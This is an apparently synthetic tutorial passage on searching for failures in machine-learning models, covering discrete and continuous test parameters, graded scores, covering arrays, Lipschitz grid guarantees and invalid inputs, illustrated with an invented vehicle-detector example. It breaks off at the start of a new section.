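# Searching for failures in machine-learning models: discrete choices and continuous ranges

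## What a failure search does and what it varies

An automated failure search varies the inputs or test conditions of a machine-learning model until the model does something wrong. Engineers run such searches on driving software, aircraft collision-avoidance systems, image classifiers and language models, because plain random testing can run for a very long time without hitting a rare failure. Before the search starts, they must decide what it may vary, and whether each item is a choice from a list, such as the weather, or a value in a range, such as the brightness of a picture. The tests that the permitted settings can produce form the reachable set, and the search cannot find a failure outside that set however long it runs.

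The methods come from three older sources. Combinatorial software testing contributed covering arrays, which are short lists of tests that include every combination of values for any few parameters. The falsification of control systems contributed the search for a single run that violates a stated requirement. Work on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give wrong answers, contributed gradient-based search. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) combined adversarial examples with falsification for control systems that contain a learned component.

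### The parts of a search

An emergency-braking test shows all the parts of a failure search. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, driving software that also runs on an experimental Lexus at the University of Tartu. The car drives down a straight road and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The search can vary three numbers: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off.

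Those three numbers, together with the values each may take, are the *parameterisation*. A *generator* turns one setting of them into a test; here it is CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic physics and sensors. Autoware Mini is the *system under test*. When a run ends, a *failure criterion* (software testers say "oracle") determines whether it counts as a failure, for instance because the car hit the pedestrian. A *graded score* measures how close the run came to failure. An obvious choice is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The literature also calls this score fitness, cost or robustness.

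The *search algorithm* uses the scores to pick the next settings. In the braking test, it begins with 20 scenarios spread over the three ranges. It favours the ones with the most dangerous scores, recombines them in pairs (one scenario's car speed with another's pedestrian distance), slightly changes some of the numbers and runs the resulting scenarios. It repeats this until the *budget*, here three hours, runs out. Budgets are a real constraint in this field. A run in a realistic simulator took Sorokin and colleagues from tens of seconds to several minutes, and at one minute a run, three hours allows only 180 tests. They developed a way to send some of the runs to a cruder simulator that was 1.8 times as fast.

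### Lists, ranges and mixtures

A *discrete parameter* takes its value from a finite list. A *continuous parameter* can take any value in a range. A search space that has both kinds is a *mixed space*. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced VerifAI, a testing toolkit that builds its search spaces from finite sets and boxes. A box consists of one or more continuous ranges, each of which is a dimension. For example, a car's position on the road is a two-dimensional box and its heading is a one-dimensional box. An array of these position and heading pairs describes all the cars on a street.

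The values of a discrete feature may or may not have an order. Low, medium and high light are ordered, so if a detector does worse at medium than at high, there is some reason to try low next. Car, cyclist and dog have no order, so a failure on cyclists gives no hint about which of the other two to try. This difference is easy to overlook in practice. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin and Friedl (2026) tested models that describe the inside of a car from a camera picture. The features they varied included a continuous one (the driver's weight), an ordered one (low, medium or high illumination) and an unordered one (whether luggage is present). To measure how much two scenes differ, they add one point for each non-continuous feature that differs and, for each continuous feature, the difference divided by the width of its range. A change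 from low light to high therefore counts the same as a change from low to medium.

Testers can often treat the same property as either a set of discrete choices or a continuous range. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), cloud, rain and fog are percentages and the sun's position is a pair of angles, while occlusion has three levels. The tester could instead have listed four kinds of weather and measured occlusion as the percentage of the object that is out of sight. Whole-number properties can also be mistaken for continuous ones. A second test by Sorokin and colleagues, on a motorway, has a table of ranges that includes two to five lanes, two to four other vehicles and a top speed of 15 to 20 metres per second. The lane count can only be a whole number, so it is an ordered list of choices even though it is written as a range.

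### A running example

In this invented example, a company tests its camera-based vehicle detector in a simulator to find out when the detector misses a car. The numbers are also made up.

| Part | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| System under test | A detector that draws boxes around vehicles and gives each box a confidence from 0 to 1 |
| Discrete parameters | Weather (clear, rain, fog, snow); vehicle colour (white, black, red, blue, orange); background (city street, motorway, forest road) |
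| Continuous parameters | Viewing angle (0 to 180 degrees); brightness (0 to 1); distance (5 to 100 metres) |
| Generator | A simulator that renders one picture from one setting |
| Failure criterion | No box on the car has a confidence of 0.5 or more |
| Graded score | The highest confidence of any box on the car, minus 0.5; below zero means failure |
| Search algorithm | Random draws, to begin with |
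| Budget | 2,000 pictures |

The lists give 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 combinations, and a tester can run all 60 at one fixed angle, brightness and distance. But the tester can't try every value in the three ranges. Even ten values for each would make 1,000 settings per combination and 60,000 pictures in all, thirty times the budget, and the detector could still fail between two of the chosen values.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) tests an image classifier in an emergency-braking system by varying a car's position across the road, its position along the road, and the brightness of the picture, each within a set range.

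### Black-box and white-box access

With *black-box access*, the tester can feed inputs to the system and read its outputs. *White-box access* also lets the tester see the system's internals. For a neural network, the most useful benefit is access to the gradient.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number alone increases slightly. Suppose the invented detector scores 0.30 on a car at 40 degrees, brightness 0.6 and 30 metres, and the slopes are −0.004 per degree, +0.5 per unit of brightness and −0.002 per metre. Adding ten degrees should lower the score by about 0.04, reducing brightness by 0.1 should lower it by 0.05, and adding ten metres should lower it by 0.02. If the search makes all three changes, the score should be about 0.19. The search then has to compute the slopes again, because they are accurate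 only near the point where they were measured.

A black-box tester can estimate the same slopes by changing each parameter slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the test. Here that requires three extra pictures per step, which is manageable. For a picture with a million pixel values, it would require a million extra runs, whereas white-box access gives all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.

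The detector's weights give the slope of the score with respect to each pixel. Calculating the slope with respect to viewing angle also requires a slope from the simulator, which most simulators do not supply. Dreossi and colleagues treat the simulator as a black box so that VerifAI works with the many simulators used in industry. An unordered list, such as a list of colors, has no slope at all because there are no values between red and blue.

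Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also call a system a black box when its internals are too complex to reason about. Formal methods can prove things about a small network from its weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for that, so the survey counts them as black boxes even if the tester has every weight. Such a network still has gradients, but the tester gives up proof. Black-box methods look for examples of failure, and finding none raises confidence without establishing that none exist. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as trading formal guarantees for scale.

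### Why pass or fail is a poor guide

In three runs of the braking test, the car might clear the pedestrian by 5 metres, 2 metres and 30 centimetres, passing each time. A search that receives only "pass" has no basis for ranking the runs and might as well pick its next setting at random. If it receives the distances, it will try settings near those of the third run, which came closest to failing.

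*Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2025) gives the example of a program with a branch that runs only if the integer x equals 42. With a yes/no result, x = 41 and x = 4,000,000 are equally wrong. With the score |x − 42|, they score 1 and 3,999,958, and every step toward 42 lowers the score. A plateau is a stretch of inputs over which the score does not change. *SHIFT* (2026) deliberately creates one with a test function whose target condition can hold only on the last day of a repeating cycle of days. The score is flat on every other day, so lengthening the cycle widens the plateau.

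Engineers can create plateaus without meaning to. Lidén Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, worked with requirements that test engineers draw as block diagrams, for example that engine speed and vehicle speed both stay under their limits. The diagram outputs 1 while the requirement holds and 0 when it does not. This output is correct, but it doesn't show the optimiser how close a passing test came to violating the requirement. They therefore translated the diagram back into a formula over the two speeds, whose distances to their limits vary smoothly.

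For requirements about behaviour over time, the usual graded score is robustness. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) explains it as the radius of the widest tube around a run such that every other run inside the tube also meets the requirement. A wide tube means a safe run. Negative scores mark failures and rank them by severity, as *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) points out. The sign is a convention. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a test fails when the score rises above a threshold, because a high score there means that the car has left its lane.

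A graded score can also be misleading. If it records only the worst moment of a run, a run with two near-failures scores the same as a run with one, and Lidén Eddeland and colleagues show a case where this hides real progress towards failure. Their alternative adds up contributions from the whole run, but a long and very safe opening may then outweigh a moment that nearly ended in failure. Differences in units can also distort the score. Engine speed runs into the thousands and vehicle speed does not, so one can mask the other when a formula combines them.

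A graded score helps most when failures are rare, but the search algorithm has to be able to use it. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, compared falsification tools on shared problems, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. One problem is a model of a car's automatic transmission, where the search controls throttle and brake. The requirement that engine speed stay under 4,750 revolutions per minute for ten seconds is easy to break. Random draws, which use no score, broke it in every trial after 7.6 simulations on average, while the guided tools ARIsTEO and ATheNA needed 29 and 221. The requirement that the car stay under a speed of 120 for twenty seconds is much harder to break, and random draws never broke it. FReaK, a tool that fits a quick-to-run model to the runs so far and picks the least robust run the model allows,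 broke it in all ten trials after about five simulations. ARIsTEO and ATheNA, which also follow a score, never broke it in their ten trials.

With a good score, the search can find cases that few people would think to test. Dreossi and colleagues used a simulated car that had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. The search varied the objects' positions, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

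### Three aims

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals a tester may have. Here, x is a complete setting of the test, p(x) is how likely that setting is in the real world, f(x) is the outcome, and ψ is the requirement.

*Falsification* is the search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ. For example, x could be an orange car in snow, seen side-on at 95 metres. One such failure is enough for debugging, and finding it doesn't require knowing how common orange cars or snow are.

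*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the x with the largest p(x) among those that violate ψ. A white car in rain at 60 metres may be a less striking failure than the orange one but matter far more, because the detector will encounter it every week. The search now needs a model of the world to supply p(x), and a score with two stages. While a test passes, its score is the ordinary distance from failure. Once a test fails, its score is −p(x), so lower is still better and the search moves from rare failures to common ones. A tester may also want to see the different ways a system breaks, so *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) looks for failures that are both likely and diverse. On driving, manipulation and walking-robot tasks, its method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

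*Failure probability estimation* measures how often the system fails, which is the probability that f(x) violates ψ when x is drawn from p. If the tests are random draws from p, the fraction that fail estimates this probability, but when failures are rare, this takes many tests. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing x from another distribution q, under which dangerous settings are more common, and weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct the bias.

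Suppose 2% of real driving happens in fog, and the tester puts fog in 500 of 1,000 pictures while keeping everything else at its natural frequency. The detector fails on 100 of the foggy pictures and 5 of the others, so the raw failure rate is 10.5%. To estimate the failure rate in real driving, each foggy failure should count for 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each of the others for 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The estimate is then (100 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96)/1,000, or about 1.4%.

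The correction works only if the tester knows q. A search that generates new tests from its most dangerous earlier ones, as in the braking test, has no such known distribution, so the tester cannot simply put its failures into the formula. Sorokin and colleagues' search found on average 2.1 times as many failures as one that used only the realistic simulator, but that ratio is not an estimate of how often Autoware Mini would hit a pedestrian.

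## Choosing the parameters and deciding which are discrete

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Google's Inception-v3 image classifier on pictures of 30 three-dimensional computer models of vehicles and street objects, using two parameterisations. In the first, each object turned on its vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees at three distances from the camera, and the classifier named 83% of the pictures correctly. In the second, the object could take any rotation and any position in the camera's view, and for the median object the classifier was right about 3% of the time. It recognised a school bus from the front but failed on one that had flipped over. The first parameterisation could not have found this failure, because turning a bus on its vertical axis never flips it over.

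Both percentages depend on the testers' choices. They picked the 30 models from about 100, partly because the classifier did well on them, which raises the first percentage. In the second test, the object could be placed far from the camera, but most of the correct answers came when it was close, so a shorter depth range would have raised the second percentage.

Varying more parameters can reveal failures that a search over fewer parameters misses. *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) tested four face-recognition networks on pairs of simulated pictures of one invented person. A network fails if it judges that the pictures show two different people. When only two numbers could vary, one for face shape and one for texture, three of the four networks had no failures. With 62 numbers (30 for shape, 30 for texture and 2 for head pose),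 a guided search found failures in all four. The network that had looked most robust with two numbers failed in 42 of 100 search runs.

Ruiz and colleagues also planted weaknesses in two networks to see whether simulated faces would expose them. They trained one without pictures of heads turned far to one side and the other without pictures of heads turned far to the opposite side, then varied only the turn of the simulated heads. Each network fell furthest below a normally trained one on the side missing from its training. Neither weakness would have shown up if head turn had not been a parameter.

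The parameters for the invented vehicle detector have gaps of this kind. They cannot produce an overturned car, a silver car or a car half hidden behind a lorry. The company should list these gaps beside the parameters, because a search that finds no failures is no evidence about how the detector handles such cars.

The gaps that matter change as models improve. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) asked people and models to choose between two names for a rotated object. The best of five image-recognition networks was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which takes both text and pictures, and 98.9% for people. Choosing between two names is easier than picking one of 1,000 classes, but a pose search that found failures almost everywhere in 2018 may well find few in a recent model.

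### Pixels or scene settings

A tester of an image classifier can vary either the pixels of a picture or the scene from which a renderer makes it. Varying the pixels can in principle produce any picture. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 256^784 possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits, and these include every grey photograph of that size. Nearly all the others are random noise, and *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) puts the chance of drawing a realistic picture at random close to zero. Pixel searches therefore usually start from a real picture and allow only small changes, so they cannot reach most realistic pictures.

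Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, tested whether changing a scene's settings could reproduce failures caused by changing pixels. They took 233 rendered pictures that the classifier AlexNet recognised and made tiny pixel changes until it got every one wrong. Then they searched for surface shapes, lighting and materials that would reproduce the altered pictures when rendered. AlexNet still gave the wrong answer in only 8 cases, and in the vast majority it went back to the right one. They acknowledge that their optimiser may have missed some solutions, but there is good reason to expect few, because one change of lighting alters many pixels together, whereas a pixel search can alter neighbouring pixels independently.

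They also searched for failures by changing the scenes directly. Using a more realistic renderer and varying lighting, colour, position and rotation, they fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 pictures, compared with 99 for pixel changes. Their search penalised visible change, so the low count doesn't show that scene failures are rare. Alcorn and colleagues used no such penalty and found wrong answers nearly everywhere. Scene settings have the advantage when changes are large. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) compared pixel changes with lighting and shape changes that had the same large maximum effect on any one pixel. The pixel changes ruined the picture, while the lighting and shape changes still looked natural.

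A scene search will almost never produce the fine noise that a pixel search finds. A pixel search that stays near a photograph cannot turn a bus over, and although rotating or shifting the flat picture also fools classifiers, it cannot show the underside of the bus. Which search to use depends on the threat. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, consider pixel changes more relevant to security testing, where an attacker crafts the noise, than to testing for ordinary use, where a camera would have to malfunction to produce it.

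### The cost of cutting a range into steps

Turning a range into a list also means that the search can miss failures between the listed values. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) varied a picture's rotation, darkness and saturation in steps of 5 degrees, 0.1 and 0.05, which gave 125 combinations. A search of those combinations cannot find a failure that occurs only between two steps. This matters more when failures are narrow. When Alcorn and colleagues changed one angle at a time from a pose that the classifier got right, the smallest turn that produced a wrong answer was typically 8 to 10 degrees. A 30-degree step can pass over such a failure and land on another correct answer.

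Suppose the invented detector fails inside a box that covers 5% of the range of each continuous parameter. That is 9 degrees of viewing angle, 0.05 of brightness and 4.75 metres of distance. To be sure of hitting a 9-degree window wherever it lies, the company must test angles no more than 9 degrees apart. Twenty angles are enough to cover the 180-degree range, with one in the middle of each 9-degree interval. Testing every combination of 20 values per parameter takes 20³ = 8,000 tests for three parameters and 20⁶ = 64 million for six.

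A random draw lands in the three-dimensional box with probability p = 0.05³ = 1/8,000. The chance that n independent draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/8,000) ≈ 23,965

For small p, the answer is always close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3. In six dimensions, it is about 192 million.

So random sampling needs three times as many tests as the grid and still misses the failure region one time in twenty. But the grid has this advantage only if the company knows the width of the failure region in advance and all the parameters matter. Suppose the detector fails in one 9-degree window of viewing angle at any brightness and distance. The 8,000-test grid covers only 20 different angles and repeats each one 400 times. Each random draw uses a new angle, so 59 draws give a 95% chance of finding the failure.

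The company's 2,000 pictures allow only 33 for each of the 60 combinations of weather, colour and background. That is enough for a grid of three values per range, which takes 27 pictures. Angles of 30, 90 and 150 degrees leave gaps of 60 degrees. If the company instead draws all 2,000 settings at random, it has a 22% chance of hitting the box that spans 5% of each range, provided the box exists in every combination. If the box exists in only one combination, the chance is 0.4%.

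Real failure regions are often much larger than this box. In the test with 62 parameters, Ruiz and colleagues found one failure in 1,000 uniform random draws on one of the networks. If failures fill about 0.1% of the space and form a single box, the box must cover on average 89% of each range, since 0.89^62 is roughly 0.001. An estimate based on one failure is unreliable, but random draws would almost certainly have missed a box covering 5% of each range. Their guided search found 51 failures in 12,587 tests, about four times the random rate.

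### When a grid proves that no failure exists

A finite grid can rule out failures between its points if the graded score changes no faster than a known rate. Let s(x) be the score at setting x, with failure below zero, and let d(x, y) be the distance between two settings. The score is *Lipschitz continuous* if there is a number K such that, for all x and y,

|s(x) − s(y)| ≤ K · d(x, y)

Suppose the score s changes by at most K per unit of distance, and every setting x in the range lies within distance r of some grid point g. Then s(x) can be at most K · r below s(g). If the lowest score on the grid is greater than K · r, the score stays above zero between the points, so no setting there can fail. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves that, for neural networks, a grid search similarly finds the lowest value to within a known error. *A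 Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses the same reasoning to bound how far an input can move before the network's answer changes.

For the invented detector, we can rescale each range to run from 0 to 1 and measure distance by the largest difference in any one parameter. With 20 values per range, no setting is more than 0.025 from a grid point. If K is 2, then K · r is 0.05, and 8,000 pictures that all score above 0.05 prove that the detector never misses the car within those ranges. If K is 40, then K · r is 1, but the highest possible score is 0.5, so no result on this grid could prove that. The company would need more than 40 values per range, or over 64,000 pictures, even if the detector were fully confident on all of them. It would also have to repeat the whole grid for each of the 60 list combinations.

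Testers rarely know K for a neural network, even though it exists for most of them. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) shows that the usual kinds of layer are all Lipschitz continuous, but K is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved that finding the exact value is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no known method does it in reasonable time for every network. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proved that it is hard even to approximate K within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. For three-layer networks, approximating K within any factor is NP-hard, a result that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) attributes to earlier work.

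Multiplying the constants of each layer is an easy way to get an upper bound, but *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (2018) points out that the product need not be the smallest valid constant. If one layer doubles differences in its first input and the next doubles differences in its second, the product is 4, although the two layers together never more than double a difference. This excess compounds over many layers. A bound that is too high still gives a valid proof, but the proof requires an impractically fine grid. Using the steepest slope seen in testing can give a value that is too low, because a steeper slope may lie between the tests.

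These results concern a network's response to its own inputs, which for a detector are pixels, but the company varies angle, brightness and distance. It would also need a limit on how fast the simulator's pixels change with those settings, but a pixel can change abruptly when the edge of a car moves across it. The argument is most useful when there are few dimensions. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) applies it to a straight line between two inputs, where K determines how closely to space the test points.

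### Numbering things that have no order

The opposite error is to treat a list as a range. Suppose the company codes white as 1, black as 2, red as 3, blue as 4 and orange as 5, and gives the search a range from 1 to 5. The search then treats white and orange as the least similar colours, and black as halfway between white and red, so averaging a white car and a red car gives a black one. If the detector scores badly on blue, the search tries red and orange next, only because their numbers are next to blue's. The score also stays constant over parts of the range, because the simulator must round values such as 3.4 to 3.

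A tester can detect this error by shuffling the numbers assigned to the colours and rerunning the search several times. If the results depend on the numbering, the search has been following a false order. *One-hot encoding* avoids this by giving each colour its own variable, which is 1 for that colour and 0 for all others. Any two colours then differ in exactly two variables, so all pairs are equally far apart. This also discards any real likeness between colours, which learned embeddings try to recover.

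Coding low, medium and high light as 1, 2 and 3 keeps the order but treats the two gaps as equal. If the simulator accepts a light intensity, it is better to use that. Angles that cover a full circle have a different problem, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are far apart as numbers but look almost the same in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues replaced each rotation angle with its cosine and sine, so that a small turn always changes the numbers only slightly. Their three angles became six numbers, and three more for position brought the search to nine. The detector's viewing angle stops at 180 degrees, so it does not need this conversion.

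### Parameters that exist only some of the time

Some parameters apply only when another parameter has a certain value. Fog density, for example, matters only when the weather is set to fog. If each car on a simulated motorway has its own speed, the fourth car's speed exists only when there is a fourth car.

Suppose the company adds fog density with ten levels and lets it vary in all four kinds of weather. This gives 40 settings of weather and density, but only 13 are different, because clear, rain and snow each look the same at every density. Testing the other 27 wastes pictures. It can also mislead a surrogate, a model that predicts test outcomes using little compute. Density has no effect in three-quarters of the settings, so the surrogate may underestimate its effect in fog.

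The solution is to choose the weather first, then sample only the parameters that apply to it. If the search algorithm needs the same number of parameters in every test, the company can set the unused ones to a default value. Identical tests then have identical settings, so the search can skip repeats. If there are only a few types of weather, the company can run a separate search for each.

### Invalid inputs

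Some settings produce tests that no system could pass. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, tested an aircraft autopilot that should reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. The autopilot fails if the nose points steeply down and the throttle is almost closed for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, climbing needs a raised nose and enough throttle, so this failure doesn't show a fault in the autopilot. It depends on both inputs together, so narrowing each input's range separately would also remove valid tests. Their method fits if-then rules to tests that passed and failed, and the rules predicted failure with 83% accuracy on average. An expert then has to decide whether each rule describes an invalid input or a real fault. Jodat and colleagues add that a system should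 still have safeguards against invalid inputs, since a pilot's mistake or a broken sensor can produce them.

The usual check for pictures is to ask people what they see. Riccio and Tonella used five test generators to collect pictures that fooled classifiers, and had two of 220 human assessors look at each picture. They counted a picture as valid if both assessors could place it in one of the task's classes, and excluded it if the two disagreed about validity. Depending on the generator, the valid share was 81% to 100% for handwritten digits, 61% to 96% for photographed house numbers and 60% to 100% for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. DLFuzz, which makes slight pixel changes and has one of the smallest reachable sets, had the highest or joint highest valid share in all three.

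A valid picture can still cause a false alarm if the generator has changed what it shows. When the generator Sinvad altered pictures of the house number 5, people accepted 90% of the results as house numbers, but only 9% of those still looked like a 5. In the rest, the classifier may have classified the new digit correctly and been marked wrong.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, repeated the exercise with newer image generators and 364 assessors. The valid share ranged from 23% to 100%. The lower figures are partly due to calculating the share from all misclassified pictures, including those on which assessors disagreed. In the worst case, a diffusion model (the type behind many current image generators) produced 95 pictures that a house-number classifier misclassified. People judged 22 of them valid, and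 only 4 of those still showed the original digit, so 4 of the 95 reported failures were real. In the best case, another diffusion model produced 71 misclassified pictures of pizza, of which 65 were valid and still showed pizza.

The share of valid tests in a random sample is a poor guide to the share among failures. *DILLEMA* (2025) introduced a generator that alters photographs using text descriptions. In a random sample of 300 of its pictures, people gave the right answer for 99.7%, but they judged only 82.7% of the pictures that the classifier got wrong to be valid. A failure search selects whatever the model gets wrong, including broken pictures, so people should check the failures specifically. Software can only partly replace these human checks. The two automated checks that Riccio and Tonella tried agreed with people 78% of the time, and both accepted every ImageNet picture as valid,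 including some that people saw as a jumble.

Testers can exclude invalid combinations before the search or filter them out afterwards. They can also lower the score of implausible settings during the search, as Byun and colleagues do. A valid picture can still be irrelevant to where the system will work. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a car that fails in snow but will drive only in a tropical city.

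### A decision procedure

For each property that might vary, the tester can ask six questions:

1. Do the values have an order? If not, use a list with one-hot encoding.
2. Does the score change gradually? Sweep the parameter in small steps with the others fixed. If the score jumps about, a range search has little to follow, and random draws or a list will do as well.
3. How many values are there? Test all of them if there are only a few. A whole-number quantity with hundreds of values can pass for a range if the generator rounds it.
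4. What does a test cost? Divide the budget by the number of list combinations to see how many tests remain for the ranges.
5. Which values or combinations would a person reject? Exclude them, and have people check a sample of the failures.
6. What would an engineer do about a failure? If the answer is nothing, fix the parameter at a typical value.

On the last question, scene settings do better than pixels. Zeng and colleagues took failures that combined changes in lighting, rotation, position and colour, and applied every subset of those changes. In one picture, rotation alone had little effect, but adding it to a colour change produced a further drop of 26%. An engineer can use this kind of explanation, which a pattern of altered pixels doesn't provide. Retraining on the failures may still be too narrow a repair. After Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on failing poses of their 30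 objects, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on other objects of the same classes was still 89.2%.

The company first sweeps each range in 11 steps on a white car in clear weather on a city street, which takes 33 pictures. The results in the table are invented.

| Parameter | Order and smoothness | Validity | Possible action | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
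| Weather | No order | Fog can hide a distant car | Collect pictures in that weather or restrict use in it | List of 4 |
| Vehicle colour | No order among the five paints | All valid | Add cars of that colour to the training data | List of 5 |
| Background | No order | All valid | Collect pictures in that setting | List of 3 |
| Viewing angle | Ordered, gradual | All valid | Add views from that side | Range |
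| Brightness | Ordered, gradual | Near 0 the picture is black | Change the camera's exposure | Range, without black pictures |
| Distance | Ordered, gradual until the car is a few pixels wide | Depends on fog | Set a maximum working distance | Range |

The company keeps fog density at the simulator's default for now, because 33 pictures per combination are already few for covering three ranges. It also adds one rule, covering several parameters, that a miss does not count if two people cannot find the car either.

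Colour could also have been a continuous parameter. Zeng and colleagues varied an object's colour as three continuous numbers, for red, green and blue. Doing the same here would let the search include silver, but also many paints that no manufacturer sells. With 2,000 pictures, the company keeps the list of colours. If orange cars fail, it can replace the entry for orange with a range of shades and find out how orange a car has to be before the detector misses it.

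## Searching lists of discrete choices

The simplest way to search a set of lists is to test every combination. For the invented vehicle detector, that takes 60 pictures at one fixed angle, brightness and distance. If the simulator always produces the same picture from the same setting, and the detector always produces the same output for that picture, the company knows which of the 60 the detector fails on. It can count the failures by weather or by colour and see whether snow accounts for most of them.

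Every new list multiplies the number of combinations. Adding six car models and four times of day would take the company from 60 combinations to 1,440. Adding ten road surfaces would make it 14,400, about seven times the budget of 2,000 pictures. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each. The device has 10^20 combinations, and most test budgets allow a few hundred tests. A computer running a million tests a second would need about three million years to try every combination.

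### Covering arrays

In a *covering array*, every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test. Testers call this t-way coverage, or pairwise coverage when t is 2. Three yes/no parameters have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Rain | Night | Trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 011 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | yes | no | yes |
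| 110 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. If the detector misses every car in the rain at night, test 110 will reveal it. If it misses only cars that pull a trailer in the rain at night, revealing the failure requires test 111, which is not among the four.

Covering arrays are short because each test covers many combinations at once. One test of Kuhn and colleagues' device sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 190 pairs of values. There are 19,000 pairs in all, so at least 100 tests are needed, and one tool covers them with 180. For 4-way coverage, there are 48,450,000 combinations and each test covers 4,845 of them, so the minimum is 10,000 tests, and about 20,000 are needed in practice. In general, if each parameter has v values, t-way coverage takes at least v^t tests. Adding parameters adds few tests, because the length of the array grows only with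 the logarithm of their number, but raising t from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of tests about a hundredfold in this example.

The vehicle detector needs at least 4 × 5 = 20 tests for pairwise coverage, because every weather must appear with every colour. Twenty are enough if the company rotates the three backgrounds through the 20 pairs. It could then use 100 pictures for each combination instead of 33 and cover the angles, brightnesses and distances more thoroughly. But the array contains only a third of the 60 combinations, so it would probably miss a failure that occurs only with one combination of weather, colour and background. With three short lists, testing fewer combinations is hardly worth this risk. Covering arrays are more useful when there are ten or twenty lists.

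A failed test also needs follow-up, because it shows that something among its 190 pairs went wrong but not which pair. The tester has to change the inputs one at a time and rerun the test until the failure disappears.

### How many parameters a failure needs

Pairwise coverage is enough only if no fault requires particular values of more than two parameters. To find out whether real faults meet this condition, Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, pairwise tests could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early version of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, pairwise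 tests found over 80% of the bugs in two categories, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes the interaction rule, under which one or two parameters cause most failures and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. NIST recommends 4-way to 6-way coverage where strong assurance is necessary. It reports that in several studies this approach found all the faults that exhaustive testing found, though this is not guaranteed.

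Only 109 of the 342 recall records had enough detail to count the conditions. A bug database also contains only faults that somebody noticed, and people are unlikely to notice a fault that needs eight conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues limit their claim to software whose parameters have few values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events.

The rule may also not hold for neural networks. Ordinary programs contain explicit conditions, and a fault may appear when one of them is met. In NIST's example, a fault appears when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. A neural network combines all its inputs, so many small effects can add up to a failure. Suppose the invented detector has a confidence of 0.75 on a white car on a clear city street, and that fog, orange paint and a forest road each lower it by 0.1. The detector still passes with any one of these changes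 (0.65) or any two (0.55), but it misses the car with all three (0.45).

A pairwise array finds this failure only if one of its tests happens to combine fog, orange and forest. But a tester who records confidence as well as pass or fail can see from tests with fewer changes that each change lowers confidence by 0.1, and predict that all three together will cause a miss.

### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

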